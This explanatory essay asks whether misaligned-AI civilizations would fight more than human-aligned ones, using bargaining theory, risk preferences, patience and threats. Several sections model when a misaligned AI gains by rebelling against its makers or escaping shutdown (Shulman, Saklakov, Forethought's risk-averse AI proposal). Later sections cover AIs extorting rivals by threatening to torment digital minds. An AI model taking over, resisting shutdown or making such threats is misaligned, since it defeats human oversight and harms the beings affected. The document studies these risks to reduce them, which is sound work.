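# Would civilizations led by misaligned AI be more prone to conflict than human-aligned ones?

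## What is being compared, and why capable civilizations would fight at all

AI alignment is the attempt to build artificial intelligence that does what its makers want. Most writing on the subject concerns the coming decades on Earth. A much smaller literature, drawing on astronomy, game theory and the study of war, concerns a more distant future in which civilizations from different planets have each spread across many galaxies and meet. By then advanced AI would very probably be making the decisions on both sides. Some systems would be serving the species that built them, and others would be pursuing goals their makers never intended. Whether the misaligned systems would fight more than the aligned ones affects how much harm a failure of alignment would do, and who beyond Earth would share in it.

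Nobody has data on such civilizations, so any answer has to rest on bargaining theory, simulations, tests of present AI models, and a good deal of guesswork.

### Where and when civilizations would meet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when civilizations might meet. Its model contains only civilizations that spread at one common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and last until another civilization displaces them. The paper uses humanity's date of appearance to estimate how often such civilizations arise, the absence of alien regions in the sky to estimate how fast they expand (slow expanders would be conspicuous by now), and the timing of major events in the history of life on Earth to estimate how steeply the chance of their arising climbs with time. On these estimates, humanity could meet another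 civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilization would end up with roughly 100,000 to 30 million galaxies.

These figures are deduced from a few assumptions, and the assumption of visibility is disputable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine-run expansion could be quiet. If so, the infrared survey that found no galaxy obviously dominated by a civilization's waste heat could have missed it, and astronomers could infer little from an empty-looking sky about how fast others are spreading.

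The larger gap for this subject is what happens where two civilizations meet. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, they simply stop expanding there. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) derives the shape of the boundary, a curved surface whose position depends on the two starting times, the distance between the civilizations and the speed of expansion. The derivation covers species that wish neither to share resources nor to fight over them, and it leaves game theory to later work. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* raises the missing question of whether two civilizations' AIs would cooperate or fight when they meet, and in what form.

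The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage that *Values handshakes* reproduces, imagined a human-built AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting an AI from the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks. Either could try to take everything, but a war would risk annihilation, use up resources that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks, and could leave even the winner vulnerable to a third party. Their makers presumably did not intend these goals, yet both AIs have strong reasons to settle, so odd goals evidently do not prevent an AI from bargaining sensibly.

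### Aligned with whom

A *human-aligned civilization* is one whose most powerful AI systems pursue what the humans behind them want. A *misaligned AI civilization* is one controlled by AI systems whose goals their makers did not intend. The two differ in *intent alignment*, which means that an AI tries to do what its human principal (the person or group it works for) wants. If the founders are another species, the same distinction applies with them in place of the humans, and "aligned" alone covers both cases.

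Whether a civilization counts as human-aligned or misaligned depends on whose goals its AI serves, not on how good those goals are. An AI that faithfully carries out a vengeful dictator's program is aligned, so the civilization it runs counts as human-aligned. An AI that escaped its makers' control and turned out to care about every creature it met would count as misaligned. Arguing that aligned AI is good AI and that good civilizations keep the peace therefore cannot settle the comparison. Real cases would also lie on a scale, since an AI may share some of its makers' aims and distort others.

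Misalignment also does not determine how an AI deals with others. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a set of proposals for research on advanced AI, lists traits worth having even in an AI that has escaped control, including an absence of spite, diminishing rather than constant or increasing returns to resources, and a decision theory that favors cooperation. Either a misaligned or an aligned AI could have all or none of these traits, so the comparison has to be made trait by trait.

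### What "more prone to conflict" could mean

One civilization may fight more often than another, fight more destructively, or cause more harm by some moral standard, and the one that is worse by one of these measures may not be worse by the others. Suppose one civilization goes to war in 10 of every 100 encounters, and each war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. Another goes to war in only 4 of every 100 encounters, but each war destroys everything at stake. The first fights more than twice as often, but the second destroys twice as much, 4 percent of all the contested resources compared with 2 percent.

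Moral harm does not always track either measure. Two machine civilizations might destroy a galaxy of lifeless matter in a war without anyone suffering, whereas carrying out a single threat to torture a population of digital minds could use hardly any resources and be far worse by most people's standards. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* makes a related distinction between conflict that is harmful by the AI systems' own standards and conflict that is harmful by human standards. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's.) Misaligned civilizations could therefore be worse in one sense and better in another. For instance, they might start more wars but suffer the worst atrocities less often, if they contain few beings an enemy could hurt. That is a guess at this point, but it shows why the comparison may have no single answer.

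### The puzzle of war

*Costly conflict* means an outcome, such as a war or a carried-out threat, that every party likes less than some available settlement. It is odd that capable agents ever reach such an outcome. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that because war is destructive, states that fight would both have done better to agree on the same final result without fighting. Saying that each side expected to gain more than it lost, or that no world government stopped them, explains little because it doesn't show what kept them from a bargain they both preferred.

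In a simple example, two civilizations claim a region of space worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy a fifth of its value. The winner gets 0.8 and the loser nothing, so each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. If both are risk-neutral, meaning they judge a gamble only by its average payoff, each prefers any sure share above 0.4. Every division that gives the first side between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore leaves both better off than war would. These divisions make up the *bargaining range*, and its width, 0.2, equals the value the war would have destroyed.

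In Fearon's general version, side A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If both sides are risk-neutral, they prefer any share for A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to fighting. In the example, *p* is 0.5 and each cost is 0.1. Unequal strength shifts this range but does not eliminate it, so a weak civilization can still get a bargain, though a poor one. If A would win nine wars in ten, A expects 0.72 from fighting and B expects 0.08, so the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92.

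More destructive weapons widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If war would ruin half the region, each side expects only 0.25 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between 0.25 and 0.75. The civilizations able to do the most damage may therefore have the widest range of acceptable settlements, which is one reason wars can be less frequent when they would be more severe.

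Fearon's argument needs three assumptions. The first is that there is one true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. The second is that the contested good is divisible. Fearon thought it usually is in practice, since rivals can add side-payments, take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Matter and energy divide at least as easily as construction contracts, though a civilization might hold a particular place sacred. The third assumption is that neither side likes to gamble for its own sake. Fearon defended it by observing that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. He compared a leader who did otherwise to a compulsive gambler, with Hitler as a possible example. This defense is the least safe to apply to AI, because it rests on what human leaders are like, and an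 AI with unintended goals need not resemble them.

He also set aside wars that come from irrationality, and wars that leaders are willing to start because other people bear the losses. Advanced AI might end the first kind. The second could survive in a human-aligned civilization if the AI served a few rulers who didn't care about those losses.

### Why rational agents might still fight

Building on Fearon, Clifton names three causes of costly conflict between rational agents, meaning agents that maximize their expected utility: private information, inability to commit, and miscoordination. Clifton argues informally that the list is complete apart from some implausible edge cases. Rational agents may also fight because at least one of them has preferences for which conflict is not costly. Clifton treats that case separately because there is then no settlement that every party prefers to fighting.

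*Private information* consists of facts about one side's strength or willingness to fight that the other side cannot check. Suppose civilization A is unsure how strong B is. A strong B would have an even chance in a war and would accept no less than 0.4 of the region. A weak B would win only one war in four and would accept 0.2. If A offers 0.4, B accepts either way and A keeps 0.6. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8, but a strong B fights and A expects 0.4. If A thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong, the lower offer gives A more on average, so A knowingly risks a war that an honest exchange of information would have prevented. B cannot solve this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement.

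Greater intelligence removes only part of this problem. Fearon pointed out that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win, so better reasoning should eliminate honest mistakes, but the two sides would still have secrets. AI systems may be able to reveal theirs, for example by letting a counterpart inspect copies of themselves, but Clifton sees a possible limit to this for complex civilizations in the far future. Their willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that only resource-intensive simulations would reveal it, and a counterpart may be unable to verify that what it was shown is genuine.

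A settlement can also fail when neither party has private information, if they cannot make a binding *commitment*. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, and both know that B will soon be able to win nine wars in ten. B could then expect 0.72 from fighting, so A could keep at most 0.28 in a settlement. War today offers A an expected 0.4. B would promise A a lasting share of 0.4 or more to avoid being attacked, but if nothing holds B to the promise, A does better to strike now. In Fearon's analysis, B's inability to commit causes this war, and the shift in power would be harmless if B could guarantee its promise. AI Safety Book's *Conflict* also lists such power shifts first among the factors that can lead AI agents to fight.

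*Miscoordination* is a different failure, and its central example is *incompatible commitments*. Suppose each civilization, before learning what the other has done, binds itself to fight if offered a share under 0.6. The two demands add up to 1.2, so war follows, although both would have preferred an even split. Being able to keep commitments reliably doesn't prevent this failure, and may be what makes it possible. Clifton takes the problem seriously even among very capable agents because they will sometimes have to commit while still uncertain what others have committed to.

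When conflict is not costly to one of the parties, the reason lies in that party's preferences. A purely spiteful agent, which values only another's loss, may find no settlement it prefers to war. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely and gives more attention to milder *conflict-prone preferences*, such as some spite or a taste for risk. These leave some settlements that both sides prefer to war, but they shrink the bargaining range and so make private information, inability to commit and miscoordination more dangerous. A negotiator who somewhat misjudges the other side can still reach a division that both accept if the range is 0.2 wide, but almost any misjudgment leads to war if it is only 0.02 wide.

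Some of the obstacles Clifton discusses belong to the early period of advanced AI, when systems may be able to start wars before they can make themselves transparent, or may fall behind a rival if they stop to try. Civilizations that have had hundreds of millions of years to prepare should have overcome these obstacles, unless they locked in bad habits at the start. The difficulty of verifying a vast and alien mind, incompatible commitments, and the parties' own preferences could plausibly remain until contact.

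### The traits that could differ

Many things that make war between distant civilizations more likely, such as slow communication and mutual strangeness, have nothing to do with alignment. The comparison depends on traits that might vary with whether a civilization's AI serves its founders. Four stand out, and each acts through one or more of the mechanisms that Clifton describes.

| Trait | What might differ | How it leads to conflict |
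|---|---|---|
| Appetite for risk | Whether a side prefers a sure share to a gamble with the same average | Changes the width of the bargaining range; makes a side readier to bet that a rival is weak |
| Threats | Who gains by making them, and who has something to lose | Private information or miscoordination: the threatener misjudges the target and then carries out the threat |
| Values | Spite, fanaticism, refusal to divide what is sacred | Preferences for which conflict costs little or nothing |
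| Commitment | Ability to prove intentions and keep promises | Eases private information and distrust; can worsen incompatible commitments |

Even if one kind of civilization were better at making binding commitments, it would be unclear whether it would fight less. Clifton warns that a partial improvement in credibility could increase losses from conflict by emboldening agents to commit to carrying out threats.

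### Why the pairing matters

A bargaining range depends on both parties, so a trait can cause war in one encounter but not in another. Suppose a trait raises the smallest share that a civilization would accept instead of war from 0.4 to 0.55. If it meets a civilization whose minimum is still 0.4, the two minimums add up to 0.95, which leaves a narrow range of divisions that both would accept. If it meets another civilization with the trait, they add up to 1.1, and no division can satisfy both. If only misaligned civilizations had the trait, meetings between two of them would end in war, mixed meetings would be precarious, and two aligned civilizations would bargain as before.

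How much that matters overall depends on how common each kind of civilization is. If half of all civilizations were misaligned and they met at random, a quarter of encounters would be between two aligned civilizations, a quarter between two misaligned ones, and half would be mixed. Humanity's success or failure at alignment changes only its own side of an encounter, so the useful comparison for Earth is how an aligned and a misaligned civilization would each fare against the same counterpart. Two aligned civilizations could still be at odds, because they are aligned with different founders, who may want incompatible things.

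What each side believes about the other also matters. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulated pairs of civilizations that could attack, hide or do nothing, and varied how much each minded destroying the other. In one set of runs, the stronger civilization faced a weaker one that might overtake it. Selfish civilizations, which did not mind at all, always struck first. When both minded a little, and the stronger one knew this and treated its rival as a reasoning agent, it never struck. When each side instead thought the other was equally likely to be selfish or not, preemptive strikes returned in up to about 23 percent of runs, though the margin of error was nearly as large as that figure.

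The simulation leaves out bargaining, and its attacks land instantly and destroy any weaker target, which makes striking first look better than it would across real interstellar distances. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often civilizations would fight. It does provide a concrete example of two well-meaning civilizations fighting because neither can see the other's intentions. Kuusela and Roy define "universalist" civilizations by their reluctance to destroy others, which is different from alignment, so a human-aligned civilization whose founders cared nothing for strangers would count as selfish.

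## Appetite for risk

Fearon's argument that rational rivals should always find a peaceful bargain assumes that neither side likes to gamble for its own sake. An agent's attitude to gambling depends on how much it values each additional unit of resources. Economists describe this with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every amount of resources. The agent prefers the option with the highest average number. An agent that values each additional unit less than the last is *risk-averse in resources*, and prefers a sure share to a gamble with the same average. One that values every unit equally is risk-neutral. One that values each additional unit more than the last is risk-seeking, and will accept a lower average share for a chance at a much larger one.

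### How the curve changes the smallest acceptable share

In the running example of an evenly matched war that destroys a fifth of the region, risk-neutral civilizations each accept any share above 0.4. If each side's utility is instead the square root of its share, war gives it an even chance of a utility of √0.8 ≈ 0.894 or of zero, which averages 0.447. A certain share of 0.2 gives the same utility, since √0.2 ≈ 0.447. Each side therefore accepts any share above 0.2, which makes the bargaining range three times as wide.

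Now suppose utility is the square of what each side gets. War then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32, the same as a guaranteed share of √0.32, or about 0.57. Each civilization therefore demands at least 0.57 of the region. These demands add up to about 1.13, so no fixed split can satisfy both.

| Pairing | Smallest acceptable shares | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Two with square-root utility | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.60 |
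| Square-root and risk-neutral | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Square-root and squared | 0.20 and 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Two risk-neutral | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Risk-neutral and squared | 0.40 and 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Two with squared utility | 0.57 and 0.57 | None |

A deal is possible if at least one civilization is cautious, even if the other likes risk. It is also possible if both have a mild taste for risk. If each civilization's utility is its share raised to some power, they can still split the region as long as the power is below about 1.47. With squared utility, they could also agree to a split if war destroyed more than about 29 percent of the region instead of 20.

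Risk-averse parties have a reason to settle even if war destroys nothing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers, each with an even chance of winning a race for total dominance. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If both powers value each tenfold increase in resources equally (logarithmic utility), the race is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000. Both would take the even split unless one had more than about a 92 percent chance of winning.

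Risk appetite also matters where a range exists but one side has private information. In the earlier example, a risk-neutral civilization A risked the low offer of 0.2 whenever it thought B was more likely to be weak than strong. With square-root utility, A makes that offer only if it is at least 73 percent sure that B is weak. With squared utility, A makes it whenever the chance that B is weak is more than one in eight. So a risk-seeking civilization would start more wars by misjudgment, even against rivals it could have settled with.

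These calculations assume that the two sides own nothing outside the contested region. If each also held 100 such regions safe from the war, the square-root civilization's minimum would rise from 0.2 to 0.3996 and the squared one's would fall from 0.57 to 0.4008, so both would act almost exactly as if risk-neutral. Hanson and colleagues estimate that civilizations would have 100,000 galaxies or more. Civilizations that large might bargain over a few border galaxies in much the same way whatever the shape of their utility. The shape would matter again if a border war could spread to everything they own.

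### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Even when two risk-seeking civilizations can't agree on a fixed split, both do better by drawing lots for the whole region than by fighting. With squared utility, an even chance of the whole region is worth 0.5 to each side, while war is worth only 0.32 because it damages the prize. Both sides prefer any lottery that gives the first side between a 32 and a 68 percent chance of winning. Some lottery is better than war for both sides under any utility function that rises with resources, because a lottery with the same odds as the war gives each side the same chance of a larger prize.

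Lotteries also remove much of the temptation to gamble on a rival's weakness, because a risk-seeking side can get the risk it wants without a war. Suppose A has squared utility and B is risk-neutral. If A can offer B a chance at the whole region instead of a slice of it, A makes the aggressive offer only when it is more than about 58 percent sure that B is weak. Without lotteries, the threshold is 12.5 percent.

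After the draw, the loser has nothing, and war is still worth 0.32 to it, so it would rather fight. A consolation prize would not solve this, because any final division leaves at least one side with half the region or less, and each civilization would rather fight than accept less than 0.57 of it. A fixed split inside the bargaining range avoids this problem, since each side prefers its share to war as long as the balance of power holds. So a taste for risk, on its own, causes war only between parties that cannot enforce a lottery. Enforcing one would require disarming the loser or binding it in advance. Forethought mentions one candidate, AI systems built to enforce an agreement even against the party that made them, but nobody has shown that this would work between great powers on Earth, let alone between civilizations.

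### When an AI with strange goals prefers a deal

The same reasoning applies to the nearer-term question of whether a misaligned AI would rebel against the people who built it. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, had argued that AIs with almost any goal would try to survive and acquire resources, which seems to make conflict with humans the default. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that this is less worrying for an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it, because such an AI is less likely to win and therefore has less motive to fight. Its choice depends on how its expected utility from cooperating compares with its utility from successful aggression and from failed aggression.

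Suppose that an AI indifferent to humans would get 1 percent of all resources by cooperating, everything by conquest and nothing if conquest failed. If it is risk-neutral, it attacks whenever its chance of success exceeds 1 percent. If its utility is the square root of its resources, it needs more than a 10 percent chance. If it can't use more than 1 percent, it has no reason to attack. The AI is equally indifferent to humans in all three cases. This is why Shulman suggested that, if safe AI proves infeasible, people might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands they can satisfy using few resources, and by credibly promising to narrow the gap between what the AI would get from cooperation and from conquest.

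Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, develops this suggestion into a detailed proposal. AI companies would try to give their systems ordinary good aims, but would also train them to be risk-averse in resources in case that failed. They would aim for a utility function of the form *u*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−α*w*</sup>, where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. Utility never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes. The AI would also accept or refuse the same gambles whether it had one dollar or a million, so unlike the square-root civilization, it wouldn't become less cautious as it got richer.

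Suppose an AI with α at 0.01 thinks a rebellion would have a 50 percent chance of winning it the universe, and that humans have a 51 percent chance of keeping a promise to pay it for cooperating. A promise of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, which is roughly 10 cents a day at a 10 percent discount rate. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the labor of a very capable system. A risk-neutral AI with the same chances would not cooperate for less than half the universe. But an AI that was much more risk-averse would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a less certain wage.

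In this scheme, the AI's cooperation depends on payment being more likely than victory, and hardly at all on the size of the payment. An outsider therefore cannot easily outbid the AI's makers. If the AI thinks its makers have a 51 percent chance of paying $394 and a stranger has at most a 50 percent chance of paying anything, it turns the stranger down even if the stranger offers the universe. Between civilizations, this suggests that a bounded AI would care much more about whether a neighbor keeps its word than about how much the neighbor offers.

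### Can people train caution into an AI?

Forethought lists both familiar and more ambitious techniques for making an AI risk-averse. The familiar ones include describing the AI as risk-averse in the documents it learns from and training it on hypothetical choices. There are two more ambitious ones. In *Resource Lottery Training*, developers would offer the AI real choices, such as $4 for sure or a 50% chance of $10, reinforce the risk-averse answer, and let the AI spend its winnings within limits. In *Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, they would leave ordinary training unchanged but pay the AI according to its score, using a formula that makes maximizing the score equivalent to maximizing the desired utility function.

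One reason for optimism about training AIs to be risk-averse is that developers can check a choice between gambles exactly, which they can't do for a vague aim like helpfulness. Another is that risk aversion is compatible with many goals. An AI could even end up wanting paperclips, as long as it still found a modest guaranteed payment attractive. The main reason for doubt is that developers can only train on small stakes, and the AI's risk aversion may not carry over to a chance to take over the world.

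Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) ran a first test of this doubt in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained a small language model to choose cautiously when little was at stake, then described gambles with astronomically large prizes. The untrained model chose the safe, cooperative option 2 percent of the time, and the model trained by the best methods did so about 70 percent of the time. This is a large change but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, not a reliable failsafe. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead trained four models to take on a written character that included risk aversion. When faced with new kinds of decision, two of the models made the intended choice in 90 and 95 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 percent after training on sample gambles. For the other two,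 training on sample gambles worked as well or better. All of these choices were hypothetical, so they show that a model can learn to choose cautiously, but not whether a powerful AI with a real opportunity would do so.

One objection from critics is that an extremely powerful AI may be more confident that it would win than that it would be paid. Thornley and MacAskill concede this, and hope to use the work of weaker AIs to align stronger ones before AIs become that powerful. In their example, an AI with $800 would attack only if it were more than 99.97 percent sure of success. Two evenly matched civilizations would presumably never be that sure, but one that met a much weaker neighbor might be.

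Another objection is that a risk-averse AI might regard other powerful agents as a permanent source of risk and take over to remove it. Forethought answers with a calculation that supposes a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe, which a successful takeover would prevent and payment would only soften. With the chances given above, rebellion leaves a 10 percent risk of the full catastrophe. Cooperation leaves a 9.8 percent risk of the full catastrophe, plus a 10.2 percent risk of a softened one. An AI with the recommended utility function cares so much about avoiding the worst case that it prefers to cooperate. The answer is sound on its assumptions, but it again requires that payment be more likely than victory, and also that payment would soften the catastrophe. Neither is guaranteed when the threat is a neighboring civilization that might one day destroy the AI.

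Critics have also pointed out that a bounded utility function can produce bold behavior in a winner-take-all world. If only victory in a total war could prevent the outcome an AI fears, resources are nearly worthless to it until they make victory plausible, and at that point each further unit is worth more than the last. Defenders of the proposal accept this but think the situation unlikely, since even a small chance of limiting the damage by other means would make the AI cautious again. I find the objection more serious between civilizations than on Earth, because a

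 civilization that meets a stranger it cannot talk to may see no other means.

A last group of critics would prefer AIs that are not cautious at all, because a bold AI is more likely to attempt a hopeless takeover early, get caught and alert everyone to the problem. Defenders of cautious AIs reply that an AI will usually attempt a takeover only if it has a real chance of success, and that developers could instead pay a cautious AI to reveal what it wants.

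### Which kind of civilization would be more cautious?

Most human wants can be fully satisfied. A person with food, safety, company and a long life would gain little from a thousandth galaxy, and Forethought suggests that such diminishing returns are a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. An AI that faithfully served people like this would choose a modest but certain share over a gamble for everything. The AI's own attitude to risk would matter little, just as a trader's caution matters little when a hedge fund pays them to take the risks it wants.

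Some human values do not have diminishing returns to resources. Total utilitarians judge a world by its total wellbeing, so for them a second galaxy full of happy people is worth as much as the first. A human-aligned civilization guided by them would value resources linearly. They might have disproportionate influence over distant space, because people who care little about remote galaxies would sell their claims cheaply to those who care a lot. Forethought describes a trade of this kind, in which someone with more linear values insures a more cautious person and ends up owning more of space on average. But the cautious majority would also be in danger if a frontier war reached home, so they would have reason to forbid one.

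Misaligned AIs could fall anywhere on the same scale. The standard example, a paperclip maximizer, values resources linearly. Other unintended goals are bounded or short-lived, such as a wish to score well on the current task. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues for satisfying such wants when doing so takes few resources. An AI with goals like these might never build an interstellar civilization, and if it did, it might want very few resources.

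Misaligned civilizations might fight more because simple maximizing goals may be common among AIs and are rare among people, and because AIs that seize power may be bolder than average. Current language models provide weak evidence for this view. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) found that alignment tuning made models more risk-averse, although *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found most of the newest models close to risk-neutral. Misaligned civilizations might instead fight less, because an AI with bounded goals would be easier to satisfy than a utilitarian one, and because developers may succeed in making AIs cautious even where they fail to make them good.

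Two civilizations with linear values can still settle, because they are risk-neutral. The range of settlements that both prefer to war disappears only when values rise faster than resources, and either kind of civilization could plausibly have such values. For example, a ruler who must be supreme and an AI whose one major project needs 55 percent of the region would both refuse an even split. Human-aligned civilizations seem somewhat more likely to be cautious, but this is a guess about which goals are common, and the difference may be small.

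### The price of caution

Caution makes war less likely partly because a cautious civilization accepts worse terms. John Nash's standard bargaining formula predicts that two parties will choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains in utility over fighting. In the running example, two risk-neutral civilizations split the region evenly. If one of them has square-root utility instead, it gets about 0.385 of the region and its risk-neutral neighbor gets 0.615. A risk-neutral civilization would fight rather than accept less than 0.4. A cautious civilization may also be easier to extort.

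This gives a cautious civilization a reason to hide its caution, or to appoint a bolder agent to bargain for it. Either move could bring back the danger that caution had removed. A neighbor that can't tell whether the boldness is real may test it with a low offer, and two civilizations that both appoint unyielding negotiators may make incompatible commitments. A human-aligned civilization whose citizens are easily satisfied could therefore look aggressive in its dealings with neighbors.

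### Patience

How much a civilization cares about the distant future also affects what it gains by fighting now. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a fixed reward at every step but runs a constant risk that humans will shut it down. Taking over removes that risk permanently but carries a one-time penalty. Suppose the risk is 1 percent per step and the AI values each step's reward at 99 percent of the previous one's. Cooperating is then worth about 50 steps of reward and taking over is worth 99 minus the penalty, so the AI takes over unless the penalty exceeds about 49 steps of reward. If it valued each step's reward at only 90 percent of the previous one's, it would cooperate even if there were no penalty.

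In the model, takeover always succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time and failure meant destruction, the AI in the first case would narrowly prefer to cooperate, because half of 99 is less than 50. But a more patient AI, which valued each step at 99.9 percent of the one before, would fight even at those odds. Saklakov also treats an aligned AI as one that would lose so much by harming humans that it never confronts them. This protects its makers but not strangers from another planet.

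Patience can narrow the bargaining range as well. Suppose a region would be useful for a billion years, but a war would interrupt its use for the first million. A civilization that cares equally about all those years loses a thousandth of the region's value. One that discounts the future so steeply that it cares mostly about the next two million years loses about 39 percent. The patient civilization therefore loses much less from the fighting, unless the war also does permanent damage.

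But patience also makes lasting cooperation possible. Forethought notes that two powers can keep an agreement without outside enforcement if each can see what the other is doing, no single betrayal can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation to resist a quick gain. Patience therefore favors peace when a betrayal would bring only a small advantage and the other side could punish it. If a single attack could settle the conflict permanently, patience favors war instead.

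It is not clear which kind of civilization would be more patient. Many humans discount the far future heavily, while an AI could have goals that span billions of years or only the next few minutes. Training might also change an AI's patience by accident. Dhoot and colleagues found that training four models to be risk-averse also made all of them more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. But any civilization that has spent hundreds of millions of years expanding has probably been patient for most of that time, so patience may differ less between the two kinds when they meet than it does among AIs and people today.

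## Threats: who would make them and who would be hurt

A civilization that wants part of its neighbor's territory may be able to get it without fighting, by threatening to do something terrible unless the neighbor hands it over. Nobody has to destroy anything if the neighbor gives in. But if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the outcome can be worse than a war, because the threatener chose the punishment for how much the target would hate it.

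### When a threat pays

Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) describes a threat as a game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept that choice or punish the victim. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome this doubt. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or seem irrational.

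Suppose a civilization has irrevocably committed to punishing a target that refuses its demand. It demands 0.1 of a region and would lose 0.01 by punishing a refusal. If the target refuses with probability *r*, the civilization expects to gain 0.1 × (1 − *r*) from compliance and lose 0.01 × *r* on punishment. It therefore expects a net gain from the threat if *r* is below 0.1 ÷ 0.11, or about 91 percent. For any demand *d* and punishment loss *c*, it expects a net gain if *r* is below *d*/(*d* + *c*).

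The harm to the target doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects how likely the target is to refuse. A target that is certain it would be punished for refusing gives in if the harm would be greater than the demand. If it thinks there is only a one in three chance that the threatener would follow through, the harm has to be more than three times the demand for it to give in.

A threatener that knew exactly how much the target minded the threatened harm could demand slightly less than that and expect the target to give in. If it has to guess, it may demand too much and have to carry out the threat. Suppose it knows only that avoiding the harm could be worth anything from nothing to a whole region to the target, with every value equally likely. If the region's value is 1, the target refuses a demand of *d* with probability *d*, and a threatener that loses *c* by punishing a refusal does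 best by demanding (1 − *c*)/2. If *c* is 0.01, it demands 0.495 and has to punish almost half the time. If *c* is 0.5, it demands 0.25 and has to punish a quarter of the time. On these assumptions, a threatener that loses less by punishing demands more and carries out more of its threats.

A threatener loses more by carrying out a threat if the target retaliates. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he gives her $1,000. By the formula above, her threat is profitable only if Bob is less than 67 percent likely to refuse. Now suppose Bob is certain to retaliate with a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money. Punishing him would then cost her $2,500, so her threat is profitable only if he is less than 29 percent likely to refuse.

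Whether a demand counts as extortion depends on what would have happened without it. *Extortion and trade negotiations* sets out some conditions for extortion: the victim does worse by giving in than if the threatener had left it alone, and the threatener does worse by carrying out the threat than by dropping it. Two civilizations that meet in unclaimed space have no agreed baseline for what being left alone would mean, so each could see its own demand as fair bargaining and the other's as extortion.

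### Refusing every threat

If a target is certain to refuse, *r* is 1, and the threatener can only lose its 0.01. A threatener that knows this has no reason to make the threat. As long as everyone believes the target will refuse, nobody tests the policy, so the target loses nothing by having it. Refusing also avoids encouraging other threateners, a hidden drawback of giving in that *Factors of extortion scenarios* emphasizes.

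A policy of never giving in to threats is much less useful if threateners can't see it. Suppose 80 percent of civilizations never give in and 20 percent always do, but threateners can't tell them apart. If a threatener gains 0.1 when a target gives in and loses 0.01 when it carries out a threat, threatening all of them still gains it an average of 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.012 per threat, and it carries out four of every five threats. It would expect to lose only if refusers made up more than 91 percent of the population.

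*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even in the extreme case where two agents can simulate each other perfectly. The target might commit to refusing, and the threatener might foresee this and give up. But the threatener might just as well commit to punishing a refusal, and the target might foresee that and give in. If both commit at once, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the punishment.

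### Who would make threats

A misaligned AI that is indifferent to suffering would treat tormenting a population of digital minds as just another use of its computers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) points out that an AI could create suffering as a tactic without wanting it for its own sake. It also suggests that an unaligned AI might be especially willing to start conflicts that lead to large-scale suffering. This suggestion is an informed guess based on the restraints such an AI may lack.

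A moral limit acts like an extra loss to the civilization that carries out a punishment. If a civilization would consider the suffering it caused as bad as losing half a region, its loss from punishing in the running example rises from 0.01 to 0.51. It then gains on average from making the threat only if the target is less than about 16 percent likely to refuse. The target may also doubt that such a civilization would carry out the threat, which makes refusal more likely. A civilization with scruples could still threaten to destroy lifeless matter, but it would seldom gain by threatening torture.

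A human-aligned civilization has these limits only if the people in charge have them. An AI that faithfully serves a ruler without scruples would make threats as readily as a misaligned one, and a ruler who enjoys revenge might even want the target to refuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that progress in alignment could give malevolent people control of a powerful technology. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* likewise warns that misaligned AI might inflict suffering to force compliance or deter opponents, and that AI aligned with flawed values might create digital suffering as a strategy in conflicts.

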